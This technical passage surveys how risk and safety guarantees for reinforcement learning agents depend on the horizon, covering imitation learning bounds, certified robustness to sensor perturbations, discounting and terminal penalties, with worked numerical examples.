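Foster and colleagues show that even this growth can disappear. Their learner picks the policy that gives the highest probability to the complete recorded trajectories, a rule that engineers already use to train language models. Suppose that the expert is deterministic and that its policy is one of |Π| candidates. With n demonstrations, the learner's extra cost is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

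8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n.

For a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations, 95% confidence and R = 1, the learner's risk is at most 0.014 above the expert's, however long the episodes are.

The proof is based on whether the learner would disagree with the expert at any point in an episode. Until the first disagreement, both visit the same states with the same probabilities, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whether the expert or the learner is in control. The learner's errors on the expert's trajectories, which can be seen in the training data, therefore directly bound its risk when it acts alone.

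This is consistent with the cliff example, which fixed the error rate per step at 0.001. Longer demonstrations contain more examples, and under the theorem's conditions the error rate per step falls about as fast as the number of steps grows. This requires the learner to use the same policy at every step. If it learns a separate rule for each step, the number of candidate policies grows exponentially with T, so the logarithm of that number and the bound both grow in proportion to T. The candidates must also include the expert's actual policy. If the best available imitation still makes mistakes at some fixed rate, the older bound applies again, and more demonstrations won't help.

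Experiments supported both parts of this. Longer episodes did not make the learner noticeably worse relative to the expert in Walker2d, where a simulated figure learns to walk, or in the Atari game BeamRider. They did make it noticeably worse in a task of closing sequences of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues found that longer bracket sequences needed a more complex expert network, so the learner had to search a larger set of policies.

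If the expert itself acts at random, the learner needs more data, because its error with n demonstrations shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n. Halving the error then takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. Foster and colleagues prove that when each step can add 1 to the loss, some problems require a number of demonstrations proportional to T² whatever algorithm is used, even if the learner can consult the expert throughout training. If the only loss is from a single catastrophe, the bound still doesn't depend on T, but the slower rate remains. The slow part of the error is proportional to the square root of the variance in the outcome, so it is small when the expert is almost always safe.

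### When actions are continuous

Foster and colleagues' result depends on the learner exactly matching the expert's action most of the time. That is realistic for words or chess moves, but not for steering angles. If the expert turns the wheel by 5 degrees and the learner turns it by 5.001, their actions never match, and the squared Hellinger distance between their trajectories is 2, the maximum.

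Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the error of a smooth, deterministic learned policy when it acts can then exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon T. This can happen even in systems where the effects of any disturbance die out quickly, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. Adding the same random noise in every state does not help.

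The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. An expert stabilises its own system but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations don't reveal which system the learner faces. The learner could stay safe in both by doing nothing, but then it would not imitate either expert. If it imitates well, its small errors compound in at least one of the two systems.

Suppose a deviation grows by 5% per step. A deviation of one millimetre becomes 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200. A robot with a metre of clearance would hit something at about step 142. Its risk can stay near zero for most of the episode and then jump to almost 1, rather than rising gradually as in the cliff example, so short test runs would give no warning.

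Simchowitz and colleagues also identify ways to avoid this problem. Ordinary behaviour cloning avoids it if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. More complex policies can also avoid the lower bound. One kind, a diffusion policy, generates actions by gradually removing noise and can vary its randomness from state to state. Another method, action chunking, has the agent take several actions in a row before it observes the state again. In simulations of a system built to be difficult, the diffusion policy drifted less than plain cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions reduced the drift further. But random inputs and no input, though worse at first, eventually stayed closer to the expert's path than any learned policy.

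More complex policies are not enough if the system is unstable on its own, like a drone that falls when its motors stop. For such systems, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from a fixed set of demonstrations can always avoid exponential growth in error, whatever kind of policy it uses. Widely spread demonstrations still help, as long as the expert keeps the system stable. An engineer with a continuous-action robot should therefore not use the horizon-free bound from the discrete theory, and should measure the finished policy's risk over full-length episodes.

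### An attacker who changes what the agent sees

An attacker can change an agent's behaviour without altering its program, for example by feeding a false position to a drone. When the true state is s, the agent observes s + δ and acts as it would in that other state. The attacker has in effect replaced the policy with another, and the size of δ limits how much the two can differ.

For a neural network, even a tiny δ can change the action completely. The usual defence is smoothing, in which the agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before acting. If the attacker's shift is small compared with σ, it hardly changes the distribution of what the agent sees, so it hardly changes the distribution of the agent's actions either.

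In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) give the attacker one budget, B, for the whole episode. The squared sizes of the perturbations may add up to at most B². The attacker can watch the episode and save the budget for the moments that matter most. Kumar and colleagues prove that even this attacker can do no more damage, in the worst case, than one who uses the whole budget to change a single number in the first observation.

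A formula for the survival probability follows. In the worst environment, the agent survives if the first number it sees, including its own noise, is below some threshold. Let s be the survival probability without an attack, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The threshold then lies Φ⁻¹(s) standard deviations above the average, and the attacker moves the average B/σ standard deviations towards it. Hence

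survival under attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − B/σ).

Kumar and colleagues construct an environment and a policy that attain their bound, so no better bound is possible for an attacker with this budget unless engineers use more information about the task. In tests on Pong and CartPole, the reward they could guarantee against any attack was higher than the average reward that undefended agents earned under one practical attack.

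Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, instead let the attacker change every observation by up to ε. Over T steps, such an attacker has a total budget of ε√T, so the survival bound becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − ε√T/σ). Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, point out that CROP covers only attackers who don't adapt to what happens during the episode. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues, with B set to ε√T, gives the same bound for attackers who do adapt.

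The following values are for a smoothed agent that survives 99% of episodes without an attack.

| Horizon (steps) | Attacker has 0.1σ at every step | Attacker has σ for the whole episode |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.978 | 0.908 |
| 100 | 0.908 | 0.908 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.908 |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 0.908 |

The last column stays constant only because the attacker's total budget doesn't grow with the length of the episode. At 10,000 steps, a total budget of σ is only 0.01σ per step if the attacker spreads it evenly. A fixed total budget is a reasonable model of an attacker who has brief access to the sensors or who would set off an alarm after enough interference, but not of a sticker on a camera lens, which distorts every image while it stays there. For that attack, engineers need the middle column and should expect to lose the guarantee somewhere between 100 and 1,000 steps unless they can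 add more noise.

How much noise an agent can tolerate depends on the task. Wu, Li and colleagues smoothed agents for the Atari game Freeway with σ up to 1.0, but found that Pong needed a σ between about 0.01 and 0.03. Relative to the noise, the same attack is therefore at least 33 times as large in Pong as in Freeway at σ = 1.0, and a per-step guarantee would last for less than a thousandth as many steps.

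CROP also includes a cruder bound on the average reward, which falls by a fixed amount for each unit of attack. For the agent in the table, this bound guarantees a survival probability of 0.19 after 100 steps, compared with 0.908, and the guarantee reaches zero at step 154. Much of the apparent decline therefore comes from the bounding method.

### Certifying each action

A guarantee can avoid the ε√T term if no attack within the limit changes any action. CROP computes a radius for each state such that no perturbation smaller than the radius can change the agent's action. If ε is smaller than this radius at every step of an episode in a deterministic environment, the attacked agent acts as it would have without the attack, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as the horizon grows.

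Kumar and colleagues criticise certificates of this kind because one vulnerable step voids the guarantee for the whole episode, even if that step is harmless. In Pong, for example, the agent's actions hardly matter when the ball is moving away from the paddle. Their method lets some actions change and certifies only the final result.

CROP uses a different method for deterministic environments. Whenever an attack could change an action, a search program tries every action the attacker could cause, plays out each resulting game and records the worst final reward. This guarantee is often exact, since it equalled the reward under an actual attack over a wide range of attack sizes. But the number of branches can double with every vulnerable step, so 20 such steps can produce about a million trajectories. In Pong, the search gave useful guarantees only for a small range of weak attacks. A random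 environment adds more branches, which the published method does not handle.

### Certificates that weigh bad episodes more heavily

A high average reward can hide a few disasters. In September, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extended whole-episode certificates to a measure that gives bad episodes more weight. If X is the total reward of an episode, they certify a lower bound on

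U = (1/β) × ln E[exp(βX)],

where E denotes the average over episodes and β is a negative number. As β approaches zero, U approaches the ordinary average. The further β is below zero, the more the worst episodes count.

A lower bound on U can give an upper bound on the risk of catastrophe. Suppose every episode with a catastrophe has a total reward of −10 or less, and the certificate guarantees that U is at least 0 for β = −0.6. Then exp(βX) is at least e⁶, or about 403, in every episode with a catastrophe, but its average over all episodes can't exceed 1. The risk is therefore at most 1/403, or about 0.0025. A guarantee that the ordinary average reward is at least 0 would be much weaker. If the best episodes earn 10, it would allow a catastrophe in half of all episodes.

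The certificate builds on Mu and colleagues, who find the lowest average reward among all distributions of trajectories within a certain distance of the one without an attack. The distance covers the whole trajectory, as in the last two rows of the first table above, so T does not appear explicitly. The search reduces to a convex optimisation problem with only two unknowns, which a computer can solve using rewards from sampled runs. Mu and colleagues obtained tighter guarantees on the average reward than Kumar and colleagues, who had to split the reward into thresholds. A survival probability needs only one threshold, so the earlier formula loses no tightness there.

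Li and colleagues tested their certificates on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft, with noise of σ = 0.05 and total attack budgets of up to 1. If a lander survives 99% of its episodes with the noise alone, a certificate limits how far an attack within the budget can lower that rate. Li and colleagues use two kinds of distance, depending on how they measure the budget. For budgets that add up the absolute sizes of the changes, they use total variation, the largest difference that an attack can make to the probability of any event. For budgets that add up squares, they use a sharper distance, which gives the formula of Kumar and colleagues when applied to a survival probability.

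| Total attack budget | Certified survival, total variation | Certified survival, sharper distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The lander's survival has no useful guarantee over most of the tested range. Engineers could extend the guarantee with more noise, if the lander still flew well, or with a certificate that uses more information about the task.

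Training with a negative β generally raised the guarantees, even for the ordinary average, and especially against larger attacks. On Lunar Lander, the guarantee for the ordinary average improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and got worse at −0.8. Li and colleagues explain this pattern with a simpler task, deciding when to service a machine. A service costs 2 and a breakdown costs 5. A cautious agent services the machine early, so a false reading of its wear is less likely to change the decision until wear is far advanced. An agent that is too cautious pays for so many services that the guarantee falls.

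The certificates also assume that the attacker changes only the first observation. If the budget adds up absolute sizes or squares, the theorem of Kumar and colleagues justifies this, since no other way of spending the budget is worse. But the assumption is unsafe for budgets that add up higher powers, which Li and colleagues also allow. With fourth powers and one number per observation, an attacker who spreads the budget evenly over 10,000 steps reaches a sum of squares 100 times as large as one who spends it all at once, which is equivalent to a budget B ten times as large. The higher the power, the closer the budget comes to a separate limit for every step, and the guarantee again depends on the length of the episode. To use these certificates against such an attacker, an engineer should first convert the budget into the largest possible sum of squares, including the factor that grows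 with T, and then read off the guarantee.

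## Choosing a discount factor, and what it leaves out

Most reinforcement learning algorithms give less weight to later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. If engineers discount future catastrophes the same way, they get a risk figure that stays below 1 however long the agent could run, even if its hazard never falls. The figure stays informative because it measures risk over shorter runs.

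### Episodes that end at random

Suppose an episode continues after each step with probability γ and otherwise stops, whatever the agent does. If no catastrophe cuts it short, it lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 10,000 for γ = 0.9999.

Let R be the risk of catastrophe before the episode stops, and suppose the hazard is h at every step. Catastrophe strikes at the first step with probability h. With probability (1 − h) × γ, the agent survives that step and the episode continues, and the risk from there on is R again. So

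R = h + (1 − h) × γ × R, and therefore R = h/(1 − γ + γh).

For the example agent, with its hazard of 0.0001, the formula gives these risks.

| γ | Average length (steps) | Risk with a random ending | Risk over exactly that many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.99999 | 100,000 | 0.91 | almost 1 |

An engineer who trains an agent with γ = 0.99 and reports a risk of 1% is therefore right about episodes of around 100 steps, but the agent will probably fail if it has to run for 10,000 steps.

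The random ending also explains why the risk at γ = 0.9999 is 0.50 instead of 0.63. About 63% of these episodes end within 10,000 steps, which lowers the risk. The rest run longer, which raises the risk by a smaller amount because an episode can have only one catastrophe.

The same reading works for any pattern of hazards. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, define a discounted safety value,

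V = (1 − γ) × (S(1) + γS(2) + γ²S(3) + …),

where S(t) is the probability of surviving t steps and the check of the starting state counts as the first step. They prove that V is exactly the survival probability of an episode with a random ending. The reason is that such an episode lasts exactly t steps with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹, so V is an average of S over all possible lengths. Equivalently, the discounted risk 1 − V counts a catastrophe at step k with weight γᵏ⁻¹, the probability that the episode would have got that far.

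A discounted risk can also be higher than the risk over a fixed run of the same average length. If a drone's battery always fails at step 10,001, a flight of exactly 10,000 steps has zero risk, but the discounted risk at γ = 0.9999 is 0.37.

### What discounting makes easier

Learning algorithms usually find a survival probability from an equation that links neighbouring states. The probability V of surviving forever from a safe state equals the average of that probability over the possible next states. For a robot parked in a perfectly safe spot, this equation becomes V = V, which any number satisfies. With a discount factor γ below 1, it becomes V = (1 − γ) + γV, and the only solution is V = 1.

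Li and colleagues prove that the discounted equation always has exactly one solution. Each round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If that error starts at 1, an exact calculation needs at most 459 rounds to reduce it to 0.01 at γ = 0.99, and at most 46,050 rounds at γ = 0.9999. A longer effective horizon therefore makes learning slower.

Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues found the same difficulty in tasks where an agent must reach a target without hitting an obstacle (*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). They also treat γ as the probability that the episode continues. With the discount, Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, converges to the right answer on a finite grid of states. Their dynamics are deterministic, so a starting state either allows success or doesn't. At any γ below 1, the discounted calculation includes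 only starting states from which the agent can succeed, and it includes more of them as γ rises.

This caution arises because the task includes reaching a target, so an episode that stops early counts against an agent that hasn't arrived yet. When the task is only to stay safe, an early stop counts in the agent's favour, and discounting makes the agent look safer than it is over a longer run. Even when there is a target, a neural network's approximation may not be as cautious as the exact solution. On the Lunar Lander task, the network of Hsu and colleagues had a false-success rate of 20%, meaning that it predicted success from states where its policy then failed.

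Discounting is most useful under a hazard floor. Every policy then has zero probability of surviving forever, so an algorithm that maximises this probability can't distinguish good policies from bad ones. At γ = 0.999, the discounted survival probability correctly ranks an agent with a hazard of 0.0001, which scores 0.91, above one with a hazard of 0.01, which scores 0.09.

Some episodes end at random. For example, a customer may leave a chat at any moment for reasons unrelated to the agent. If the chance of leaving is the same after every step, the discounted risk is exactly the risk the operator wants to know.

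### Catastrophes that come late

The weight γᵏ⁻¹ on a catastrophe at step k shrinks quickly. At γ = 0.99, a catastrophe at step 500 counts for less than 0.7% of one at the first step. Suppose an agent can choose between a 1% risk now, followed by permanent safety, and certain catastrophe at step 500. It will choose the second, because the discounted risk is about 0.0066, which is less than 0.01. This is sensible only if the episode will probably end before step 500.

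An agent can also lower its discounted risk just by delaying danger. Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems*, where an agent can either wait safely or try to reach a goal. In one version, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.08, ends in catastrophe with probability 0.02 and otherwise changes nothing. If the agent tries at every step, its eventual risk is 0.2. If it tries at only one step in a hundred, chosen at random, its eventual risk is still 0.2, because it continues until it either succeeds or ends in catastrophe. At γ = 0.99, however, its discounted risk falls from 0.18 to 0.018.

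The agent can halve the real risk by tossing a coin at the start to decide whether to keep trying or wait forever. Omidi and colleagues prove that policies that treat every visit to a state alike can do far worse than policies that depend on the result of such a toss.

When the reward is for reaching a target, discounting mixes safety with speed. Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction*, showed that the discounted objective is then the probability of reaching the target before both failure and a random ending. They note that it favours early arrivals but does not depend on when failures happen. For example, a short route might take 10 steps and succeed 95% of the time, while a long one takes 100 steps and never fails. At γ = 0.99 the short route scores 0.86 and the long one 0.37. The agent prefers the long route only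 when γ is above about 0.9994.

A safety filter based on discounted values can also miss risk that accumulates over a long episode. Li and colleagues' filter replaces any action whose discounted safety value is below 1 − δ. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, a constant hazard of 0.0005 per step passes this test at every step, but an agent facing that hazard survives 10,000 steps less than 1% of the time.

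### Letting γ approach 1

Li and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed policy, the discounted value approaches the probability of surviving forever as γ approaches 1. The proof splits the sum at a step late enough that S(t) has almost stopped falling. The terms after that step are all close to the limit, and the total weight of the earlier terms goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

The qualifier "for any fixed policy" is needed because no single γ is high enough for all policies. An agent that waits 100,000 steps in a safe place and then drives off a cliff has a true risk of 1, but at γ = 0.9999 its discounted risk is only 0.00005. A γ closer to 1 would make this agent's discounted risk high, but an agent that waits a hundred times as long would still have a low one.

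Alur and colleagues proved that discounted rewards can't exactly express safety over unlimited time. In *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) cite this proof and approximate safety by giving a reward of −1 once, on catastrophe, and letting γ approach 1. In one proposition they choose the discount factor before the policy, and the waiting agent is a counterexample to that proposition. Their method's guarantees are still valid because they check each finished controller without a discount.

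Chakraborty and colleagues ran the planner with its default γ of 0.95, which corresponds to an average episode of 20 steps. They acknowledge that they did not measure the resulting error and that it may affect longer tasks more. On five random 20-by-20 grids with holes, their method never found a controller with a survival probability above 0.5. A rival tool found one for four of the five, so such controllers existed for at least those four. The discount may have caused these failures, but they kept it fixed, so its effect can't be separated from other causes.

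Omidi and colleagues measured the effect of discounting on a simulated inverted pendulum with bounded noise. They computed the starting states from which some policy can keep the pendulum within its limits forever, then compared them with the states accepted by an older method that discounts a safety margin. The older method accepted slightly too many states when the discount factor γ was about 0.99 or 0.98 per step, and the excess was larger at 0.97. Every policy has some chance of failure from each of these extra states. Setting γ to 1 gave the closest match, but the older method's proof of convergence does not apply at that value.

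### Keeping safety undiscounted

An algorithm can discount the task reward without discounting safety. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) does this with a shield that enforces the safety limits at every step, though its proof requires known, deterministic dynamics.

Omidi and colleagues replace the discounted sum with a long-run average. At every step, the agent scores 1 outside the catastrophe state and 0 inside it. The average stays at 1 in a run without a catastrophe and eventually falls to 0 in a run with one, because the agent never leaves the catastrophe state. The expected long-run average is therefore the probability of never having a catastrophe, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find a policy that keeps it above a required level.

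In one test, a ship in a windy river tries to reach a port without hitting an island or the banks, and can anchor safely in a patch of shallow water. When the required survival probability is 95%, the best policy reaches the port only 8% of the time and anchors 87% of the time. When the requirement is 65%, the best policy never anchors permanently. It reaches the port 67% of the time and crashes 33% of the time. The ship can meet a high requirement here only because it has somewhere safe to stop.

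The certificate also depends on the model used to compute it. Omidi and colleagues estimated the effect of each action in each state from 100 samples of the noise. If an action had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given state, the catastrophe would be missing from 100 samples more than a third of the time, and the calculation would then treat that action as perfectly safe.

If the deployment has a fixed length of T steps, engineers with a model don't need a discount or an infinite horizon. They can use dynamic programming to find the policy with the highest probability of surviving all T steps. That policy may have to depend on how many steps are left, which takes more memory but is otherwise harmless.

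### Discounted cost and the chance of any violation

Many safe learning algorithms limit an expected discounted cost instead of a discounted risk. Let Pₜ be the probability that the agent is in an unsafe state at time t, with t = 0 at the start. If each unsafe step costs 1, the expected discounted cost is

C = P₀ + γP₁ + γ²P₂ + …

The discounted sum Σₜ γᵗPₜ is the expected number of unsafe steps before the episode ends at random. Step t takes place only if the episode has continued t times, which has probability γᵗ, so it adds γᵗPₜ to the expected number.

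*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) mistakenly uses (1 − γ)γᵗ, the probability that the episode ends exactly at time t, where it needs the probability that the episode lasts at least until t. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, an episode lasts 100 steps on average and should earn 100, but the paper's formula gives 1. The error is a constant factor, so it doesn't change which policy is best, and the paper's safety theorems don't rely on it. It would matter to anyone who used the formula to convert a limit on steps into a discounted limit.

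Policies with the same expected discounted cost can have very different risks, because one long violation can add as much to that cost as brief violations in many separate episodes. The same is true of undiscounted costs.

This problem disappears for irreversible catastrophes, because the agent remains in the unsafe state. Multiplying C by 1 − γ then gives the discounted risk, apart from a factor of γ that depends on how one counts the first step. Engineers who model catastrophe as an absorbing state can therefore use ordinary cost-limiting algorithms to control the discounted risk. Late catastrophes remain a problem, because a discounted risk limit of 0.1 at γ = 0.99 allows a policy that always ends in catastrophe at time 230.

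Li and colleagues make a related objection, that expected-cost limits let an agent break the rules in particular states. In tests on a simulated running robot with a speed limit, a method that limited expected cost reduced violations but did not bring them close to zero, while their own filter did. However, the tests counted unsafe steps per episode, which is itself an expected cost, so they don't directly show how many episodes contained a violation.

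### From a discounted constraint to safety up to time T

A sufficiently strict limit on the discounted cost does bound the chance of any violation up to a chosen time. Paternain and colleagues state the limit in terms of the discounted frequency of unsafe states, F = (1 − γ)C. Their theorem says that if

F ≤ δγᵀ(1 − γ),

then the agent stays safe at every time from 0 to T with probability at least 1 − δ.

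The proof starts by dividing both sides by 1 − γ, which gives P₀ + γP₁ + γ²P₂ + … ≤ δγᵀ. The terms after time T are nonnegative, so the inequality still holds without them. The remaining weights are all at least γᵀ, so P₀ + P₁ + … + P_T is at most δ. By the union bound, the probability of being unsafe at any of these times is also at most δ.

With δ = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and T = 500, the discounted frequency must stay below 0.0000066. The limit is this strict because violations near time 500 get very little weight, so even a small discounted frequency can leave a high probability of a violation then. The limit can't be looser in general, because an agent that is unsafe for a single step at time T, with probability δ, has a discounted frequency exactly equal to it.

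Engineers can relax the limit by choosing γ to suit T. The expression γᵀ(1 − γ) is largest at γ = T/(T + 1). For T = 500, this is about 0.998, and the permitted frequency is 0.000073. The permitted frequency rises to δ/(T + 1), or 0.0002, under a companion theorem by Paternain and colleagues that averages over the 501 times from 0 to 500 without a discount.

The improvement is much larger when catastrophes are irreversible. An agent that has had a catastrophe by time T is still in the unsafe state at every later time, so F is at least γᵀ × P_T. The condition F ≤ δγᵀ is therefore enough to keep P_T at or below δ, and at γ = 0.99 it is 100 times as lenient. The table below gives the largest constant hazard that passes each test for δ = 0.1 and T = 500. The largest hazard that actually keeps the risk at or below 0.1 is 0.00021.

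| Test | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.998 |
|---|---|---|
| F ≤ δγᵀ(1 − γ), for any unsafe state | 0.000000066 | 0.00000015 |
| F ≤ δγᵀ, for irreversible catastrophes | 0.0000066 | 0.000076 |

At γ = 0.99, the general test requires a hazard about 3,000 times lower than necessary. With a better γ and the stronger argument, this factor falls below 3.

Paternain and colleagues prove that if some policy stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − δγᵀ(1 − γ), then some policy will pass their test. In the example, that threshold is 0.9999934. No policy can meet it under a hazard floor, so the theorem doesn't apply, but the table shows that a policy can still pass the test if the floor is low enough.

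In their experiment, an agent had to reach a goal past five obstacles, with γ = 0.95 and a required safety level of 0.999 for each obstacle. If that requirement applies to the discounted frequency, the theorem gives no guarantee from time 77 onwards. The learned policy avoided the obstacles in simulation, but each check used 500 evaluations. Even 500 runs without a collision would show with 95% confidence only that the risk is at most 0.6%.

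### Choosing γ and reporting the result

If a deployment ends with the same probability after every step, γ should be 1 − 1/L, where L is the average number of steps. For chats that average 1,000 steps, γ is 0.999 and the example agent's risk is 0.091. This risk is an average over short and long chats. About one chat in a hundred would go on for more than 4,600 steps if nothing went wrong, and the risk over 4,600 steps is 0.37.

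Real lengths may follow a different pattern. If 90% of chats last 100 steps and 10% last 9,100, the average is still 1,000 but the risk is 0.069. An operator with records of past chats can avoid choosing γ by averaging the risk over the recorded lengths.

Either method works only if the ending does not depend on the agent's behaviour. If operators tend to stop an agent when it gets close to danger, a discount will misstate the risk. If an episode ends because the agent has finished its task, engineers should model "finished" as a safe state that the agent never leaves, so that no discount is needed to represent the ending.

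For a deployment of exactly T steps, engineers should calculate or measure the risk over T steps. If their software can produce only a discounted risk R, they can still use

risk over T steps ≤ R/γᵀ⁻¹,

because every catastrophe in the first T steps has a weight of at least γᵀ⁻¹ in R. For an agent with a hazard of 0.00001 and T = 10,000, the true risk is 0.095, and the choice of γ has a large effect on the bound.

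| γ | Discounted risk R | Bound on the risk over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.0099 | 1 |
| 0.9999 | 0.091 | 0.25 |
| 0.99999 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

If γ is too low, late catastrophes get almost no weight and the correction for them is very large, while a γ that is too high includes many catastrophes that would happen only after the deployment ends. A good default is γ = 1 − 1/T, which keeps the risk over T steps below 2.72 times the discounted risk R. When R is above 0.37, this bound is close to 1 or higher, so it is of little or no use and engineers need the direct calculation.

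The choice of γ also depends on the length of a step. At ten decisions per second, γ = 0.99 corresponds to an average of 10 seconds. Doubling the control rate without changing γ halves that time to 5 seconds. Replacing γ with its square root, about 0.995, keeps it at about 10 seconds.

A report should give γ and the average episode length it implies, and state whether the reported figure is a discounted cost or the probability of any violation. It should also state whether the discount applies only to training or also to the final guarantee, and give the risk over the longest run the operator intends to allow. For the example agent, the report could read: "If an episode stops after each step with probability 0.001, independently of the agent's behaviour, the risk of catastrophe is 0.091. Over exactly 10,000 steps, the risk is 0.63."

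## Setting a terminal penalty

Engineers often try to make an agent safe by subtracting a large number, the terminal penalty, from its reward when a catastrophe happens, then training it as usual. They usually guess the size of the penalty, but they can use simple arithmetic to calculate what bound a given penalty puts on the risk of catastrophe, and how quickly that bound weakens as episodes get longer.

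### From reward to risk

Suppose the task rewards in an episode never add up to more than R, and a catastrophe costs C once. Let V be a policy's average total reward, penalties included. The average penalty is C × risk, so V is at most R − C × risk, and therefore

risk ≤ (R − V)/C.

Suppose a delivery robot can earn up to 1 per step. It works carefully, earning 0.8 per step with a hazard of 0.00001. A catastrophe ends its earnings and incurs a penalty of 3,000.

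| Horizon (steps) | Highest possible reward R | Value V | Bound on risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 766 | 0.078 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 7,328 | 0.89 | 0.095 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 48,673 | 1 | 0.63 |

R grows in proportion to the horizon, so a fixed penalty gives a weaker bound as episodes get longer. The bound is loose because it counts every point the robot fails to earn as possible evidence of catastrophe, including points lost by working slowly. If the engineers know that this policy never earns more than 0.8 per step, they can set R to 8,000, and the bound at 10,000 steps improves to 0.22. If they record task reward separately from penalties, they don't need the inequality, because the average task reward minus the average total return is exactly C × risk.

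The same reasoning gives a bound, before training, on the risk of the policy that training will produce. Suppose a known reference policy earns an average task reward of G with risk ρ. The best policy under the penalty has a value of at least G − Cρ, so its risk is at most ρ + (R − G)/C. With the careful policy as the reference, this bound is 0.095 + 2,387/C over 10,000 steps, or 0.14 for a penalty of 50,000. If the trained policy's value is e below the best possible, the bound rises by e/C. The bound never falls below the reference policy's risk, however large C is.

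Discounting keeps R fixed however long the episode is. At γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 per step add up to at most 100. But discounting also shrinks late penalties, so the inequality bounds only the discounted risk. For the careful robot with a penalty of 3,000, the discounted risk is at most 0.0077 at any horizon. Dividing by γᵀ⁻¹ gives a bound on the undiscounted risk, which is 0.057 over 200 steps. Over 500 steps the bound exceeds 1, so it is vacuous.

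### The threshold in a deterministic environment

If nothing is random, a large enough penalty makes the best policy perfectly safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) calculate how large the penalty must be. They call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet a failure but leads to one whatever the agent does, for example when a car is too close to a pedestrian to brake in time. Let H be the longest possible delay between an action that makes failure unavoidable and the failure. After failing, the agent receives a penalty of C at every step forever.

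The proof compares the best outcome of an unsafe action with the worst outcome of a safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent earns at most r_max for H steps and then pays C at every step, for a total of at most

(r_max × (1 − γᴴ) − C × γᴴ)/(1 − γ).

After a safe action, it can avoid failure forever and earn at least r_min per step, which adds up to r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is always better if

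C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

Thomas and colleagues count H from the state that the unsafe action leads to, but their proof needs the count to start one step earlier, so H should be 1 larger than their count gives.

A penalty of C per step forever equals a single penalty of C/(1 − γ). These are the thresholds for rewards between 0 and 1.

| Delay H (steps) | Cost per step, γ = 0.99 | Single penalty, γ = 0.99 | Single penalty, γ = 0.999 |
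|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 | 105 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,100 | 649 |

The threshold depends on H and not on the length of the episode, so a penalty that works for an hour of driving also works for a year of driving. It rises steeply with H because discounting shrinks a late penalty and the agent collects reward while it puts off the failure. If an agent can put off a failure for 500 steps, raising γ to 0.999 makes the necessary penalty 23 times smaller.

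The threshold also depends on how engineers write the reward. If they subtract 1 from every reward, so that rewards lie between −1 and 0, the single penalty for H = 10 rises from 10.6 to 111. Failure now ends the agent's losses, so the penalty must also outweigh that benefit.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general version for a single penalty. If the penalty is above a finite threshold, every optimal controller avoids failure wherever that is possible and is the best of the safe controllers, so in theory a penalty can't be too large. In the paper's example, a robot on a shelf loses 1 unit of reward per second until it reaches the far end, five seconds away, but gains 1 per second while it falls off the edge. If the agent discounts rewards by a factor of e every second, the penalty for hitting the floor must be above 4.4 for a one-second fall, 295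 for a five-second fall and 43,900 for a ten-second fall. If it discounts by the same factor every ten seconds instead, the threshold for the ten-second fall is only 28.

Their second example is a simulated satellite with γ = 0.6. A reward of 1 at the target orbit and 0 elsewhere needs only a penalty above zero. A reward of 1 for being near the right height at any speed needs a penalty of 111, because a satellite that is certain to crash can still collect reward before it does. A reward that is reduced for high speed and fuel use needs a penalty of 136. Massiani and colleagues recommend applying the penalty at the earliest sign that failure is unavoidable. For the shelf robot, that means penalising the step over the edge rather than the landing.

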